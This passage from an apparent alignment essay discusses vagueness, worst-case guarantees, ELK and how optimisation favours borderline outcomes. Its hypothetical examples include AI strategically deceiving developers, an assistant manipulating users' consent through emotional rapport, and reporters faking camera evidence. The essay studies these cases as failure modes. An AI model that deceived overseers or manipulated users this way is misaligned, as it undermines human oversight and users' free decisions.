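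In the discussion of *My research methodology*, Christiano accepted that few failures are so different from what people want that they can hope to avoid them in the worst case. He thought that an AI's strategic deception of its developers might be an exception. He compared it to unzipping a malicious file and finding that the computer now sends every keystroke to a distant server. Programmers who write their code properly should be able to prevent that, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. By contrast, he expected law-breaking in general to be hard to exclude. Even a clearly defined failure may be impossible to avoid. Everyone knows what it means for a bridge to fall down, but Christiano saw no reason to expect that anyone could design a bridge that stays up in the worst case.

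### How optimisation makes borderline cases common

A guarantee against clear failures doesn't rule out borderline outcomes, and a powerful AI may pick exactly those. Suppose an AI runs a care home as cheaply as it can, with a guarantee that it will never make the residents clearly unhappy. It considers millions of plans. Good care is expensive and the guarantee rules out neglect, so the cheapest remaining plan might be a drug that leaves the residents calm and smiling but unable to remember anything they used to enjoy. People would disagree about whether these residents were happy. The vagueness of "happy" hardly mattered when almost nobody was in this condition, but this plan would put every resident in it.

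Suppose that only one plan in a million leads to a borderline outcome, but those plans score higher than all the others. An AI that picks the best of 1,000 random plans will choose a borderline one about 0.1 percent of the time. If it picks the best of a million, the figure is 63 percent, and with 10 million it is 99.995 percent. Testers who looked at a few thousand random plans would probably find no borderline ones.

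This can happen even if the AI is not hostile. In *Optimization Amplifies*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues that any optimisation, not only the adversarial kind, drastically changes small probabilities and small errors. An AI's scores are likely to be least accurate for borderline outcomes, because people have given it little guidance about them. Some of those scores will be too low and others too high, and an AI that looks for the highest score will find the ones that are too high.

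Ordinary ways of collecting data add to the problem. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that training data and evaluations often filter out contested cases or reduce people's different values to a single number. They tested four current models on 91 such cases and found that the usual measures of helpfulness and safety could miss failures in how the models handled them.

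AI can also create new borderline cases. In one of Spizzirri's examples, developers train an assistant to get the user's explicit approval before it does anything important. The assistant learns to build emotional rapport with users, because trusting users are easier to help. They then approve actions they would never have approved without this rapport. Nobody had needed to decide whether "consent" meant explicit approval or a decision free of manipulation, since the two usually went together. A definition that settled every case known during training might not settle this one.

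Even with this rejoinder, the argument from vagueness still fails, because a guarantee that covers only clear cases is still possible. But if a powerful AI spends most of its time in borderline cases, that guarantee will rule out little of what it does. The rejoinder depends on borderline plans scoring better than other plans. If they didn't, the AI would choose them only once in a million times.

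### Keeping people safe and leaving the hard questions to them

One way to remove the advantage is to treat borderline outcomes as failures. The family of a care home resident could demand that she be happy on every sharpening of "happy", not just on some. Christiano and colleagues take this approach to human safety, arguing that something has already gone wrong if it has become unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy.

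The AI still has to recognise that an outcome is borderline. A reporter that is reliable only in clear cases might call the drugged residents happy, and the search for easy plans would then select the drug. Christiano and colleagues address this by asking how things came to look normal. It may be debatable whether the residents are happy, but it is plainly false that they look happy because they are going about their ordinary lives.

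A rule against borderline outcomes also excludes some improvements that nobody can yet evaluate. Christiano and colleagues accept this because they think people can leave those decisions to their wiser future selves, as in the chain of delegates. Until then, the AI needs to plan for the distant future only if it is competing with an unaligned AI that does so.

This approach assumes that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complicated plans on their behalf. It also assumes that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good. The first assumption could fail in an emergency. If a rival AI released a deadly virus, every plan that kept people alive might involve altering their bodies in ways that nobody could confidently call safe. The rule would then reject every plan, and someone would have to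 decide which borderline outcome to accept.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that subtle manipulation is a more general weakness. An attacker might infect someone with a virus that slowly changes her values. She would still be alive, well fed and apparently content, so she would pass every ordinary check. A solution to narrow ELK would show whether the people on camera were really alive, but it would not distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons nobody understands. A more ambitious version might report that something she would disapprove of had influenced her decision, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they have explored could do this.

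They rely instead on such manipulation being "rare by default", since it happens only when someone chooses their actions very carefully. This is why they would compare a person's conclusions across many possible futures, as in the paperclip advertisement example.

This responds directly to the rejoinder about optimisation, because it uses the rarity of a strange result as a warning sign. But it works only if the comparison includes futures that nobody has selected. Suppose that 3 of 1,000 possible advertisements would make the owner devote her life to paperclips, and a marketer has narrowed the choice to those three. If the AI compares only the futures that the marketer might bring about, the owner devotes her life to paperclips in all of them, and the manipulation looks like her considered opinion. The AI has to include the other 997 advertisements, which the marketer would never show. Christiano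 and colleagues admit it is unclear whether anyone can ask an AI such questions about what could have happened, and they think this may well remain an open problem even if somebody solves narrow ELK.

People's values can also change without anyone manipulating them. Großmann suggests that people who deal with AI every day may gradually become more willing to let it act independently. A person today might see this as a corruption of her values, while her future self sees it as progress. If the change happens in nearly every future, it will not look unusual when futures are compared. ARC's plan therefore reduces the need for a definition but does not remove it, because somebody still has to say which changes of mind count as growth.

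### What each diagnosis calls for

The right response to a problem depends on which obstacle it faces.

| Obstacle | What can help | What does not help |
|---|---|---|
| No settled standard | New concepts, or a choice between rival standards | Faster computers |
| Conflicting demands | Dropping or weakening a demand | Sharper definitions, if the demands conflict on every sharpening |
| Missing evidence | Correct labels, better sensors or access to a network's internal workings | More computation on the same evidence |
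| Too much computation | A better algorithm, or a restricted class of systems that are easier to check | A new definition of an already exact target |

New concepts may help when people have an idea of what they want but can't yet state it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that written principles such as "be helpful" have too little structure for an AI to reason with. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the principle doesn't determine whether giving them would be helpful. The paper therefore calls for representations of values with more structure than plain text.

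If several readings are equally reasonable, people need a fair way to choose one and apply it consistently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that American law has many ways to keep interpretations of ambiguous rules consistent, and that alignment researchers have largely neglected them. It proposes giving AI models guidance on interpretation and tests whether this makes their judgements agree more.

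Aiming for greater agreement makes sense when a rule has no single correct reading, but it can be dangerous when there is a fact to get right. Ten reporters that all predict what a human viewer would believe will all report that the stolen diamond is still in the vault. People who mistake a hard problem for an undefined one may adopt a definition that makes it easy. If the owner defined "safe" as "visible on camera", every plan that fakes the picture would count as a success.

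The opposite mistake is to treat an undefined problem as a hard one. Developers who believe that Maria has a true favourite among her three jobs might train larger and larger models to find it. A model may well produce an answer, but an accident of its training, such as the order of the examples, will have determined which one. Maria might take the result for a discovery about herself, when nobody has made the decision. The same could happen on a larger scale if developers asked an AI to find the correct balance between liberty and equality and no such balance existed.

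Money spent on computation is also wasted when the obstacle is missing evidence. A larger reporter trained on the same mistaken labels can become better at predicting the mistakes. If developers wrongly conclude that two demands conflict, they may give one up unnecessarily. For example, a developer who accepted Minai's argument might tolerate occasional deception as unavoidable in a useful agent, even if some training method could have produced a useful agent that never deceives.

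Developers who face a computational obstacle can sometimes avoid it by building only systems designed to be easy to check. They would miss this option if they took a theorem that no method works for all programs to mean that no program can be checked. But if the real problem is that they have no standard for what to check, restricting themselves to simple systems will only give them an efficient check of the wrong property.

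The diagnosis also matters for policy. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that AI development should stop until "the alignment problem has been solved". If the problem has no settled standard of success, companies and regulators could argue indefinitely about whether it had been solved. A pause would need a more definite condition for ending it, for example that independent testers can no longer find a clear case of a model deceiving its overseers. Großmann instead concludes that waiting for a solution could delay measures society already needs, such as preparing institutions to cope with AI's effects.

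In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Christiano argues that proving a problem unsolvable would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems, because nobody wants an unaligned AI. The argument from vagueness is unlikely to have this effect, because a company could reply that it had adopted its own precise definition and met it. Critics would then need to show either that this definition gets a clear case wrong or that no method succeeds on any admissible definition.
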